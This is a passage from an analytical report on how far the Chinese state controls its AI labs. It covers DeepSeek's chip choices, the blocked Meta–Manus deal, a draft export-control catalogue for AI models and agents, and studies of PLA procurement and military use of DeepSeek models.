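DeepSeek's return to Nvidia is the most useful of these facts. If officials had ordered it to train on Ascend, they later changed their minds or let it disobey. More likely, they strongly advised it to use Ascend and accepted a technical failure as a reason not to. The state probably influenced which chips DeepSeek tried in 2025, but it did not decide which ones the company finally used.

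The import limits are formally only a restriction, but they can come close to direction without anyone giving a lab an instruction. American rules already kept Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China, so blocking the H200 as well left labs with few options except domestic chips and computing power abroad. Each company also had to explain why it wanted the chips, so officials learned about the labs' plans.

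After Nvidia stopped shipping in November, it became harder to tell whether a lab was using Huawei chips under orders or by choice. If DeepSeek trains V5 on Ascend in 2027, that will be weak evidence of official pressure, because almost any Chinese lab in its position would want a domestic supplier. A published NDRC condition tying Nvidia imports to domestic training would be much stronger evidence. So would insider accounts that officials told DeepSeek not to use H200s that it wanted to use and was allowed to buy.

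### Pressure on other labs

The limits on Nvidia purchases also applied to companies other than DeepSeek. Officials warned Chinese AI companies in general about the H20, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all needed permission to buy the H200. Rivalry with the United States explains this better than a wish to punish successful labs, because the policy concerns a foreign product and covers every major buyer. Success may even have helped companies get chips, since those reportedly chosen for the scarce permits were among China's strongest AI developers, and there is no sign that weaker labs got chips more easily.

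The 2025 reports describe officials encouraging only DeepSeek to train on Huawei's Ascend chips. Officials had good reason to start with DeepSeek, because no Chinese lab was better known after R1, and a leading model trained on Huawei chips would show other companies that they could do without Nvidia. Other labs may have received similar advice without reporters hearing of it.

Any official pressure to use Huawei chips had little visible effect on the largest Chinese models. Chinese developers have trained models with around a trillion parameters on domestic chips, according to 凤凰网. But it found that, as of September 2026, the companies behind the largest models, including Baidu's Ernie 5.0, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, had not advertised any of them as trained on domestic chips. A company that had managed this would have good reason to say so, so most of these labs were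 probably still training their biggest models on Nvidia hardware, more than a year after officials began encouraging DeepSeek to stop.

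## Controls on selling AI companies and models abroad

While limiting the chips that labs could import, Chinese officials also began to control the sale of AI companies and models abroad. In April 2026 they ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a Singapore-based AI start-up with Chinese founders. In October two ministries proposed export controls on China's most capable models.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

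Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The agent attracted great attention in spring 2025, and that summer the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. In December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion and build the agent into its own products, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine 南风窗.

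Several Chinese ministries began investigating less than two weeks after the deal became public. In April 2026 the NDRC's office for security reviews of foreign investment prohibited the purchase and told the parties to reverse it. Manus announced in August that it had ended the deal and was operating independently again.

The order was based on China's system for reviewing foreign investment, which is separate from its export controls. The review rules, in force since 2021, let officials examine foreign takeovers of important technology companies on national-security grounds. They cover indirect investment, so a Chinese business is still subject to review if its parent company is registered abroad. Officials can also make a buyer undo a completed deal. It is less clear that the rules apply to a company that has moved its core staff out of China. Officials evidently cared more about where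 the founders had developed the technology than about where the company was now based. A research institute at Fudan University criticised Manus for "bathing" on its way abroad, apparently meaning that it had washed off its Chinese origins in Singapore before selling itself to an American buyer.

In a separate investigation in 2026, officials were examining whether Manus and other AI start-ups had broken export-control laws by leaving China, according to three people cited in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times. Founders who take code and know-how with them when they emigrate may be exporting technology, even if they never sell the company.

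CISTEC noted that Manus's chief executive was also under an exit ban. Chinese officials have far more direct power over an executive in China than over a company in Singapore, so the ban may have done as much as the review order to make the parties comply, though there is no direct evidence of this.

Manus shows that a Chinese AI company can face strict controls without training a frontier model. Its agent ran on other companies' models, including Claude, from the American company Anthropic. Rivalry with the United States explains the order against the sale better than a policy of controlling only the labs with the best models, since the buyer was one of the largest American AI developers. The case is weaker evidence about whether unsuccessful companies can escape such controls, because Manus was successful. Officials might have ignored an obscure start-up that sold for a few million dollars.

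### American investors and overseas deals

The state also began to limit who could invest in AI companies. In late April the NDRC and several other agencies told leading AI firms, including ByteDance, Moonshot and StepFun, to refuse American capital in their next funding rounds unless they got clearance, according to The Next Web.

The evidence for this instruction is weaker than for the Manus order, because no agency has published the instruction. It may also have been informal. One of Reuters' sources said that officials met with technology companies a month or two later and raised the possibility of new measures to restrict who could fund AI start-ups. They would have had less reason to do so if a general rule already existed.

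A clearance requirement can have much the same effect as a ban, because funding rounds often close within weeks and a founder who has to ask several agencies about one investor may choose another. DeepSeek had little to lose from the requirement, since its outside investors are domestic, but Moonshot had more at stake. It was one of several start-ups that considered moving their legal home back to mainland China after the Manus order. Chinese technology companies often register a parent company offshore, which makes it easier to take foreign money and list abroad. Officials had signalled that companies with this structure would find it harder to get approval for a domestic stock-market listing.

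In early June the State Council issued rules on overseas investment, which took effect on 1 July. They tightened control of foreign deals that involve Chinese investors, technology, data or national security. 荣 explains that these rules govern what companies and their owners do, while the export catalogue defines which technologies the state wants to protect. Officials had to stop the Manus sale after Meta announced it, but founders who tried a similar sale now would have to deal with the rules much earlier.

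### Talks about foreign access to models

By early July, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which administers export controls, had spent about a month discussing possible limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. NDRC officials, Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) attended the meetings. The Straits Times attributes this account to three people familiar with the discussions. The ministry, the NDRC and the companies did not respond to Reuters' questions.

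Two of the sources said the participants discussed limits on both closed and more open models, and the talks also covered the companies' unreleased models. One source said officials talked about making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. Nothing was settled, and two sources said any limits might apply only to future models.

Two sources said Chinese officials also feared that Mythos, a model Anthropic designed for cybersecurity professionals, could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. This gave Beijing a reason to want a Chinese equivalent and to keep it in the country once it existed.

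Some Chinese lawyers had already suggested much stricter limits than the ministry later proposed. At a roundtable in May, summarized in a journal of the Supreme People's Court, legal experts discussed tiered rules for open-source AI. Developers of basic tools would only have to file a form, while more advanced technology would need a security review. Developers could not publish the most sensitive frontier models, or could release them only within China. If officials had adopted the top tier, it could have ended the open releases that made DeepSeek famous.

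### The draft export catalogue

On 16 October, MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of controlled exports, along with 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine (Announcement No. 48 of 2026). They invited comments until 15 November, so the tests below come from a draft and could change.

The catalogue lists prohibited technologies, which companies may not export, and restricted ones, which they need a licence to export. Companies may export unlisted technology freely but must still register the contract, as MOFCOM explained to reporters in July 2025. A separate export-control law covers technology with both civilian and military uses. The law firm Han Kun (2026) noted in *AI 企业出海（三）* that regulators had been scrutinising transfers of core AI technology more closely since 2025, well before the draft.

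| Technology | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models, by training data | Trained on China's "core data" | Trained on "important data", whatever the model's size |
| Large models, by scale or ability | None | At least 10^26 operations of training compute, or at least 2 trillion parameters, or capability in the global top ten |
| Agents | Built specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, and also high-performing | Above set levels of performance |
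| Cybersecurity tools | Generate and alter malicious code | Help to find software vulnerabilities |
| Hardware | None | Designs for advanced AI chips; key technology for clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips |

Chinese data law distinguishes important data from core data, the more sensitive category, which covers information that bears directly on national security or the foundations of the economy. No model faces an export ban simply for being powerful. Even a huge model trained on ordinary text would at most need a licence, whereas any model trained on core data would be banned, however small. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes an industry researcher who says that "core large models" would be prohibited and "important large models" restricted. That wording is misleading because "core" and "important" describe the data, not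 how good the model is.

An agent is banned only if it is meant for sensitive work and reaches a high level of performance. The ban would probably not cover a simple assistant for filling in defence paperwork or an excellent general-purpose agent, though the latter would probably need a licence.

For restricting an agent, the draft offers two routes. On the first, any one of three abilities is enough, according to 荣:

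- It can break a task into at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy in the planning and 90% success on the individual steps.
- At least 60 agents can work together, taking no more than twice as long as a single agent and agreeing at least 85% of the time.
- It can use at least 200 outside tools, choosing the right one at least 90% of the time and succeeding at least 90% of the time when it combines three or more.

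These levels are not very demanding. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its steps, with independent failures, will finish a 20-step task without a failure only about 12% of the time (0.9^20). Rong (荣) expects that workplace agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu could all need licences if the companies transferred them abroad.

The second route is for agents that make fast decisions. An agent must meet all three conditions: plan at least 20 steps ahead or coordinate at least 10 agents, control at least 10 units with a delay of no more than 200 milliseconds, and beat more than 90% of humans at a standard game. 荣 places this part of the draft under military-civil fusion and advanced defence technology. The systems most likely to qualify today come from video games. Tencent and NetEase have built programs that outplay almost all top professionals at complex battle games. The companies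 could still sell the games abroad but would need a licence to transfer the decision-making software. This requirement does not oblige either company to give the software to the army. Officials probably included such software because directing many units at once has obvious uses in drone warfare.

### Which models cross the lines

A rough calculation shows how high the compute line is. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each token of text and each parameter that the model uses to process it. Two of the six run the text through the model, and the other four calculate the corrections. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and the calculation counts only those active ones. A model with 100 billion active parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would therefore need

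6 × 100 billion × 30 trillion = 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

That is less than a fifth of 10^26. Training after the main run adds to the total, but it would have to use more than four times as much computing as the main run to reach that threshold.

The compute test almost certainly leaves out V4-Pro, DeepSeek's best-known model of 2026. Training it on 33 trillion tokens would have taken 10^26 operations only if the model used about 505 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for every token, and it uses far fewer because most of its experts are idle for any given token. The test may therefore matter mainly for future models.

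The parameter test covers more models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Baidu's Ernie 5.0, which all have more than 2 trillion parameters, according to 荣. V4-Pro is below that threshold too, but 荣 counts it among the world's ten best models, which is enough by itself to restrict it. The top-ten test is the hardest to apply, since rankings differ and can change within weeks. A company starting work on a foreign contract might not know whether its model will need a licence by the time it signs.

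Most of these models would still be exempt from control because their makers have already published them. The ministries exclude technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Anyone can download V4-Pro and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, so there would be little point in controlling their export. The exemption doesn't cover Ernie 5.0, which is closed.

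The exemption covers past releases, but a lab would need a licence to publish a new model above one of the thresholds. That licence would be automatic, according to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). MOFCOM described the procedure as close to "report and export immediately". This is much less strict than what the lawyers discussed in May, and it lets DeepSeek continue to release open weights. But officials would also learn of each frontier release in advance, and an automatic licence is easier to withdraw than a right to publish without permission.

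The rules would also affect a lab that withheld its strongest model for safety or commercial reasons. If DeepSeek kept a top-ten model closed, it could not use the public-domain exemption and would need a licence to hand the model to a foreign customer. It could still let foreigners use the model through its own app, so it would lose only some of its foreign business.

The top-ten test is the clearest documentary evidence so far that success at the frontier can bring restriction. A lab would need a licence because its model ranked among the world's best, while a weaker lab with an otherwise similar model would not. MOFCOM also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced, so the control should ease when a lab falls behind. One would expect this if officials were protecting success, but the control is still meant to keep technology from foreigners, so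 rivalry remains part of the explanation. The licence requirement would also restrict labs without directing their work.

### Why apps and APIs are exempt

Most foreigners who use a Chinese model never receive a copy of it. They use an app or website, or connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API). The model's parameters stay on the company's computers, and customers receive only the answers. According to a MOFCOM question-and-answer text in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), the main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Under that test, a company that sells answers to foreign customers is providing a service, and it exports technology only if it hands over the parameters.

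| What a company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers it through an app, website or API, or as online software | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on a customer's device | Outside the controls |
| Runs it abroad on the company's own cloud | Licence needed, but it can be automatic |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's computers | Licence needed |
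| Publishes the weights for the first time | Licence needed, but it can be automatic |

The exemption for devices does not fit the ministry's test very well, because a model on a foreign customer's phone has left China. Officials may think models small enough to run on a phone reveal little. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) notes that companies could also generally still export goods they made with the listed technologies. For example, a Chinese chip designer could sell its processors abroad but would need a licence to transfer the designs.

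Commercial interest must also have influenced these exemptions. Chinese labs have won foreign customers through low prices, and requiring a licence for each foreign user would hurt them badly. The ministry said it had consulted major companies before publishing the draft. The July discussions had been about foreign "access" to models, which could have included apps and APIs. By October, the ministry was proposing to control only transfers of the technology itself, so the companies may have won the most important argument. The exemptions also suit China's diplomacy. MOFCOM promised extra help with exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed, according to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026).

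### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

The registration requirement in the October announcement took effect at once. Until the final catalogue replaces the draft, companies must register with MOFCOM before they export any listed technology, giving the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected price. The requirement also covers exports already under way on 16 October. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

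A company must register if it transfers ownership of the technology to a foreign party or licenses it for use abroad. It must also register if a foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of technology in China. This would cover many foreign takeovers, since the buyer of a company gains control of its technology even if none of it is sent abroad. MOFCOM can add other cases by notice.

Six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately replied to requests for comment, according to Stan (2026) in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. The account is close enough to the state to be a credible source for this, but the post was probably also meant to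 reassure the industry, since it added that AI companies could carry on business as usual.

It is unclear what the two companies obtained. The announcement describes a duty to supply information but no requirement for MOFCOM to approve exports during the interim period. However, the account's phrase "obtained … rights" suggests that someone gave permission. Perhaps officials already treat registration as a form of approval, or the account overstated a filing. DeepSeek's published models were exempt, so its registration most likely concerned a new release or a licence for a foreign customer.

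DeepSeek was one of the first companies to go through the new procedure, and it finished within a week. That is weak evidence of heavy control over what it may publish. A refusal, a long delay, or a new model published only inside China would be stronger evidence.

### Beijing's case and American limits on Anthropic

MOFCOM says that the revision is a routine part of managing technology trade and does not target any country. The ministry has a reasonable case on procedure. China has had the catalogue since 2001 and also revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025. This time the ministries published a draft, invited comments and set numerical limits for many technologies. That gives companies far more certainty than the secret list of AI staff who need permission to travel. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States, the European Union, Japan and others also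 manage technology exports, and that China needs to stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" its most advanced work.

The revision was unusually large. In July 2025 the ministries added one technology, for making battery materials, and removed three, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025). In October 2026 they proposed adding 40 and made companies start registering exports on the day the consultation opened. The revision also followed a year in which officials blocked the Manus sale and limited American investment. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the draft as Beijing's latest attempt to guard tools it considers vital to competition with Washington.

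The ministry also defends the controls on safety grounds. It says that criminals or other hostile groups could use AI that writes malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, and that the controls help keep AI under human control. Safety is a good reason to ban the export of such tools, but it does not explain the controls on solar panels. It also applies only partly to the top-ten test, which would restrict a highly capable model even if it were harmless. The draft probably serves both safety and economic rivalry.

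Four months earlier, in June 2026, the United States had used its own export controls on AI models. The Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable after new safeguards were in place, but in July only some "trusted" American organisations could use Mythos.

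The American order cannot have started China's policy, because Chinese officials had stopped the Manus sale and told labs to refuse American money two months earlier. The timing does suggest that the order influenced Beijing, since MOFCOM held its meetings at around the same time and officials there were worried about Mythos. The American government went further than China in cutting foreigners off from using the models at all. Under China's draft, a customer in California could still use a restricted Chinese model through an app.

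## Which companies win the Chinese military's AI contracts

The controls on travel, investment and exports show how far the state restricts AI labs, but not whether the labs work for the military. The best public evidence of military work is the PLA's procurement notices. The PLA's armaments department launched a website for these notices to "break procurement barriers", according to DefenseMirror's *China Unveils Military Weapon Procurement Website*.

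CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published three analyses of PLA procurement notices, covering who wins the PLA's AI contracts, what the PLA asks bidders to build, and which chips it wants. CSET's accounts of the winners do not mention DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax or Zhipu. The military does ask for some of these labs' models, but mostly gets them through other companies.

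### How CSET identified AI contracts

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, studied award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. Some announced the winner of a competition, and others named a single supplier that the PLA had chosen without one.

The researchers first searched the notices for a long list of Chinese terms, such as "neural network" and "swarm". They then compared each result's project title with further lists of words that suggested an AI project or ruled one out, and had an OpenAI model judge the notice against a written definition. If these two checks disagreed, a person decided. This left 2,857 notices.

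The definition was broad, covering drones, AI chips, virtual-reality trainers and data collection but not medical systems. Many of the "AI contracts" therefore have nothing to do with language models. Most of the 12 awards to JOUAV, a Sichuan drone maker, were for drones and related technology.

A total of 3,789 organisations bid for these contracts, and 1,560 won at least one. About three-quarters of the notices listed a price, and those prices total $535.5 million, or roughly $256,000 per contract. The number of notices rose 20%, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although the study gives the increase as 16%. An earlier CSET study, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), examined nearly 350 AI equipment contracts from 2020, but its scope was different, so comparing the two totals is a poor way to measure growth.

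### State groups, universities and newer private companies

McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts, counting a subsidiary's awards towards its parent. They divided these organisations into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", which are companies that report no state ownership.

| Type of supplier | Organisations with at least two awards | Awards | Total disclosed value | Average disclosed value |
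|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The figure of 410 is an estimate based on the total value, the average value and the share of awards without a price. On that estimate, nontraditional vendors won nearly half of these organisations' contracts but only 26% of the money. State-owned enterprises won about 63% of the money.

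The military's long-standing partners won the most contracts. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92. China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), a state-owned maker of radar and other military electronics, won 90. The state groups that build China's missiles, warships, tanks and military aircraft each won at least 26. Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of seven universities with close ties to the defence industry, won 33. Among civilian universities, Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts and Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones.

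Only one nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won as many as 20 contracts. Its work included a speech-translation system and decision-support software. The company used to be a subsidiary of iFlytek, the speech company that the science ministry put on the national AI team in 2017. iFlytek reportedly sold its stake in 2021, but the new owners included iFlytek executives.

A typical private winner is much smaller and fairly young. Two-thirds of the 243 nontraditional vendors started after 2010, and 208 had less than $10 million in registered capital. For example, Beijing Magicode, which sells virtual combat simulations for training and war games, won three contracts. Its office is in a military-civil fusion industrial park.

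Vendors classed as nontraditional can still have ties to the state. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker with six contracts, is one example. Its founder came from a state aircraft-design institute, and two provincial-level governments made large investments in it. Tengden also sold the PLA's Rocket Force a combat drone, the TB-001. McFaul and colleagues describe the sale as one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapons system.

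In *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push*, policy analyst Sun (2026) goes further than CSET, writing that private firms, not the state's own arms makers, are "doing most of the delivering". This may be true of tools built on DeepSeek's models, since Cheung and Lau found that private companies had won most of the contracts for them. It isn't true of CSET's broader data if measured by the value of contracts instead of their number.

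### What the military asks for

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years. Military units use these requests to describe what they want and invite companies to bid, often on something no one has built yet.

Many units wanted software to help commanders make decisions. Some of it would gather news, social media posts and business data to predict unrest or political tension. Other systems would combine reports from many sensors to find and track targets. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once, over more than 200 miles. Other armies want such software too, but the PLA has an extra reason, because it doubts its officers' judgement and hopes AI can compensate.

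The PLA also wanted to counter American strengths at sea and in space. American submarines are hard for China to detect, so units asked for software that recognises vessels from underwater sound and predicts the water temperatures that affect sonar. Others asked for algorithms to work out satellites' orbits. The PLA also requested tools to make fake videos, recognise masked faces and recover deleted data from phones.

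Little of this requires a frontier language model. Finding a submarine depends mainly on good sonar data and a program built for that purpose, and a company that makes chatbots has neither. A general-purpose model is more useful for translating documents, summarising reports and writing software, which are only part of what the PLA wants.

Most of the projects had small budgets, and deadlines were often only three to six months away. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting and expects some of the projects to fail. They found no requests for major weapons systems. They also cannot tell how many of the requests produced anything that works.

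Many but not all requests also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years. This rule would have excluded DeepSeek, founded in 2023, from bidding at any time in the period, but it would not have stopped an older company from offering a system that ran DeepSeek's model.

### The military's demand for computing power

In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (CSET, April 2026), McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests between 2023 and 2026 for advanced American-designed AI hardware. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 processors, which American rules bar from export to China. It wanted to use DeepSeek and Alibaba models in research on electromagnetic and infrared signals. In July 2024 another unit sought to rent time on a supercomputer and required the supplier to have certain Nvidia chips.

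Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, had argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips for military work, but some units requested them. Many other procurement notices required Chinese technology. The requests don't show whether the chips were delivered, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot judge how many American chips the PLA uses.

The laboratory's order was tiny compared with the thousands of H100s needed to train a frontier model. The larger of the two models it named has 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on two 80-gigabyte H100s. Sixteen would be enough to run several copies or to adapt the model to a special task.

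The published examples suggest that the PLA runs and adapts models built by others, though its other requests may be larger, and secret ones could be much larger. McFaul and Bresnick likewise believe that commercial labs, not the government, are developing China's most capable AI. If so, the PLA depends on those labs' progress, and the state has a military reason to care about their success even if they never sign a defence contract.

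### Where the frontier labs stand

Frontier labs' models mostly reach the military through integrators, companies that combine other firms' hardware and software into a working system. An integrator can download an open-weight model, install it on servers cut off from the internet and connect it to a unit's own documents.

The best-known integrator is Shanxi 100 Trust, a company with 266 employees in a coal-mining region. It sells servers based on Huawei chips and is cleared for classified projects. Cheung and Lau report that it won one of the biggest PLA contracts connected with DeepSeek's models. In February 2026 the PLA banned the company from military procurement for a year for submitting false documents in a bid.

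Sun argues that small firms like 100 Trust win because DeepSeek's model is free. Every bidder can offer the same model, so the contract goes to whoever can install it fastest. Sun adds that companies which depend on Chinese chips have a reason to prove their loyalty by working for the military. The first point makes sense, but the evidence is thin because Sun examines only one company in detail. Cheung and Lau also say that 100 Trust's defence contracts were all for AI hardware, so its servers and security clearance may have mattered more than its speed.

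The pattern seems similar for the other labs. An October 2024 notice specified Zhipu's GLM models for a military office network, according to a US congressional report described in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The winner of that contract could be anyone able to install the models. The military has also explored using Moonshot's and MiniMax's models on closed networks, according to ChinaTechNews's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026).

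DeepSeek and Alibaba are both based in Zhejiang, which has become a centre for AI, yet only five of CSET's 338 repeat winners have their headquarters there. This is further evidence that neither lab wins contracts repeatedly, but CSET does not list all five. Either lab could also be among the roughly 1,200 organisations that won only once, which CSET did not research.

Alibaba is the most disputed case. In June 2026 the Pentagon added it and Baidu to a list of companies that it says support China's military (Stan, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies list*, 2026). Alibaba denied any military ties and threatened legal action (Tech Times, *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30*, 2026). The listing is weak evidence of direct sales to the PLA, because American law also lets the Pentagon list companies that contribute to military-civil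 fusion in other ways.

iFlytek comes closest to being an exception. It makes language models of its own, the PLA has asked for them, and its former subsidiary is the military's leading nontraditional supplier of AI. But iFlytek's ties to the security services are much older than the current race in language models. It helped build voice-surveillance systems for the police, and the United States restricted exports to it in 2019. Its military business therefore owes little to success at the frontier.

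### Why a direct contract would matter

If a lab had a contract with the PLA, its engineers would probably adapt the model to military needs and fix it when it failed. The lab might also provide unreleased models. It would know what the military was doing with its work and would have to satisfy the military as a paying customer. Over time, the military could influence what the lab built next, which would be a form of military direction.

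When an integrator downloads a lab's model and sells the military a product that uses it, the lab earns nothing from the sale and can't easily object, because it published the weights under a permissive licence. The military gains a useful tool but no influence over the lab's research, and it can't count on getting the next model if the lab stops publishing its weights.

In an arrangement between these two, an integrator might pay a lab for technical support or a custom version of its model. The notices that CSET describes list the winner and up to three bidders, but not subcontractors, so they would not show such help.

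Frontier labs have little financial reason to bid for the open contracts. All the contract prices disclosed over two years total about 3% of the $15.8 billion DeepSeek raised in its second funding round. A lab that sold directly to the PLA could also lose foreign customers and face American sanctions. Classified work may pay better, but staying out of the open market would make business sense for the labs even if officials had never discussed it with them.

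### What the notices leave out

The most serious gap in these studies is the lack of classified contracts, because the PLA is likely to keep its most sensitive AI work secret. None of the studies would have found a secret contract with a frontier lab. The PLA can also invite a company that does well on a public contract to bid for others that it never advertises.

The data on contract winners and on requests for proposals both end in December 2024, about three weeks before DeepSeek released R1, so they can't show whether the PLA approached DeepSeek after it became famous. Probasco and colleagues do mention requests for DeepSeek's models. If those requests come from their main set of documents, some PLA units wanted the models before R1.

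Counting contracts can also mislead, because a $5.1 million data system from a CETC institute counts the same as a minor software job. Sun argues that if 100 Trust had to falsify a bid despite its security clearance, the number of contracts it had won was a poor guide to its abilities.

Outside researchers are finding it harder to check the evidence. Probasco and colleagues write that the requests they used are no longer online, and they left out references to individual documents partly because the documents are sensitive, so readers have to trust CSET's account. Chinese officials had already begun to police how such documents circulate. Global Times (2024) reported that the military found a tendering company had improperly forwarded procurement announcements by WeChat and email and kept classified files on ordinary computers. Outsiders still have some access, since the congressional investigators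 were able to cite a notice from January 2026.

### What both sides of the fusion debate can claim

There is now some evidence that military-civil fusion works. Chinese experts estimated that only 2% of private high-tech firms did defence work in 2019. CSET has since found 243 companies without declared state owners that repeatedly won AI contracts. An article in the Indian newspaper Mint concluded that the campaign "appears to be producing results" in AI.

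Of the 243 companies, 73 were founded between 2015 and 2017, when Xi was making military-civil fusion a national strategy. The policy may have encouraged some of these foundings, but the timing doesn't show that it did, because China's technology industry was growing quickly anyway.

The researchers' evidence that state-owned enterprises face real competition is weaker than it looks. They cite the fact that nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts they were known to have bid for, while state-owned enterprises won 63%. But the notices list only the three most competitive bidders, and the comparison covers only organisations that had won at least twice. It leaves out companies that tried repeatedly and failed, so the figures can't show how hard it is for a newcomer to win a contract.

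Sceptics can point out that state groups still receive most of the money and that the market for major weapons remains largely closed to private firms. The contracting process also supports their view because it does not look like conscription. The PLA advertised its needs, thousands of organisations chose to bid, and the PLA paid the winners.

Private companies that want military work can now get it more easily than before, but the procurement notices show no sign that companies that stay away will be forced to bid. CNAS's 2021 brief found no law that compelled companies to take part in military-civil fusion, while its *Red Lines* (2026) says that the Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". The procurement data fit the 2021 brief better, at least for the open market.

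The private companies that sell AI to the PLA mostly specialise in areas such as drones, simulation and satellite data, or have older ties to the state. They did not become suppliers by building China's best language models. If success with frontier models had been drawing labs into military work before 2025, Alibaba or Zhipu would probably have been a prominent supplier by then, but the open contracts show no sign of that.

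## Military use of DeepSeek's models and contacts with Zhipu

Chinese military hospitals were using DeepSeek's models within about two months of R1's release. By July 2026, military buyers were seeking a DeepSeek model for a facility where troops practise cyberattacks. CSET's contract data stop just before R1's release, so the evidence comes from news reports, patents, research papers and later procurement notices. These sources show fairly well what the PLA wants from DeepSeek's models, but contain almost nothing about what DeepSeek itself does for the PLA. The most specific public claim of contact between a frontier lab and a military unit concerns Zhipu.

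### Hospitals and evacuation plans

The South China Morning Post reported in March 2025 that the PLA was using DeepSeek for support work, according to *China’s Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025), a brief from FDD, a Washington institute that favours tougher policies towards China. Hospitals under the Central Theatre Command, which defends Beijing, used DeepSeek to suggest treatment plans to military doctors and to plan data storage. Nanjing's defence mobilisation office published a manual on using DeepSeek to plan emergency evacuations.

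These were cautious choices, because a doctor can check a suggested treatment before acting on it and a planner can correct an evacuation route. Civilian hospitals and local governments could use the same software for similar work.

In February 2025 the state newspaper Guangming Daily was already claiming that DeepSeek was "playing an increasingly crucial role" in bringing AI into the military. R1 had been out for less than six weeks, so the claim can hardly have rested on much experience. According to FDD, the authorities had earlier tried to censor reports that the PLA used Baidu's Ernie model. But they were willing to advertise DeepSeek's military connection, which is a good reason to discount the more enthusiastic claims from 2025.

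### A count of the tenders

Two reviews of Chinese documents came out in October 2025. Cheung and Lau found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, examined hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. It found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated DeepSeek's use, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The two reviews are not fully independent, because Reuters saw Cheung and Lau's work before publication. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Cheung and Lau had collected.

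On a very rough comparison, DeepSeek's models featured in a few per cent of the PLA's published AI business within nine months of R1's release. This sets the "dozens" of documents in six months against CSET's count of 1,249 AI award notices in the last eight months of 2024, or roughly 940 per six months. The PLA's procurement site carries around 25,000 notices a day, so even a hundred documents in six months would be about one in 45,000, but that total is a less useful comparison because it includes purchases such as food, fuel and furniture.

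### Three systems

In February 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Reuters described it as powered by DeepSeek. If the model was R1, Norinco had only weeks to work with it, far too little time to design a vehicle. Most likely the P60 already existed and the engineers added a downloaded model, perhaps to interpret orders or plan a task. Steering at that speed requires reactions within a fraction of a second, which dedicated driving software normally handles.

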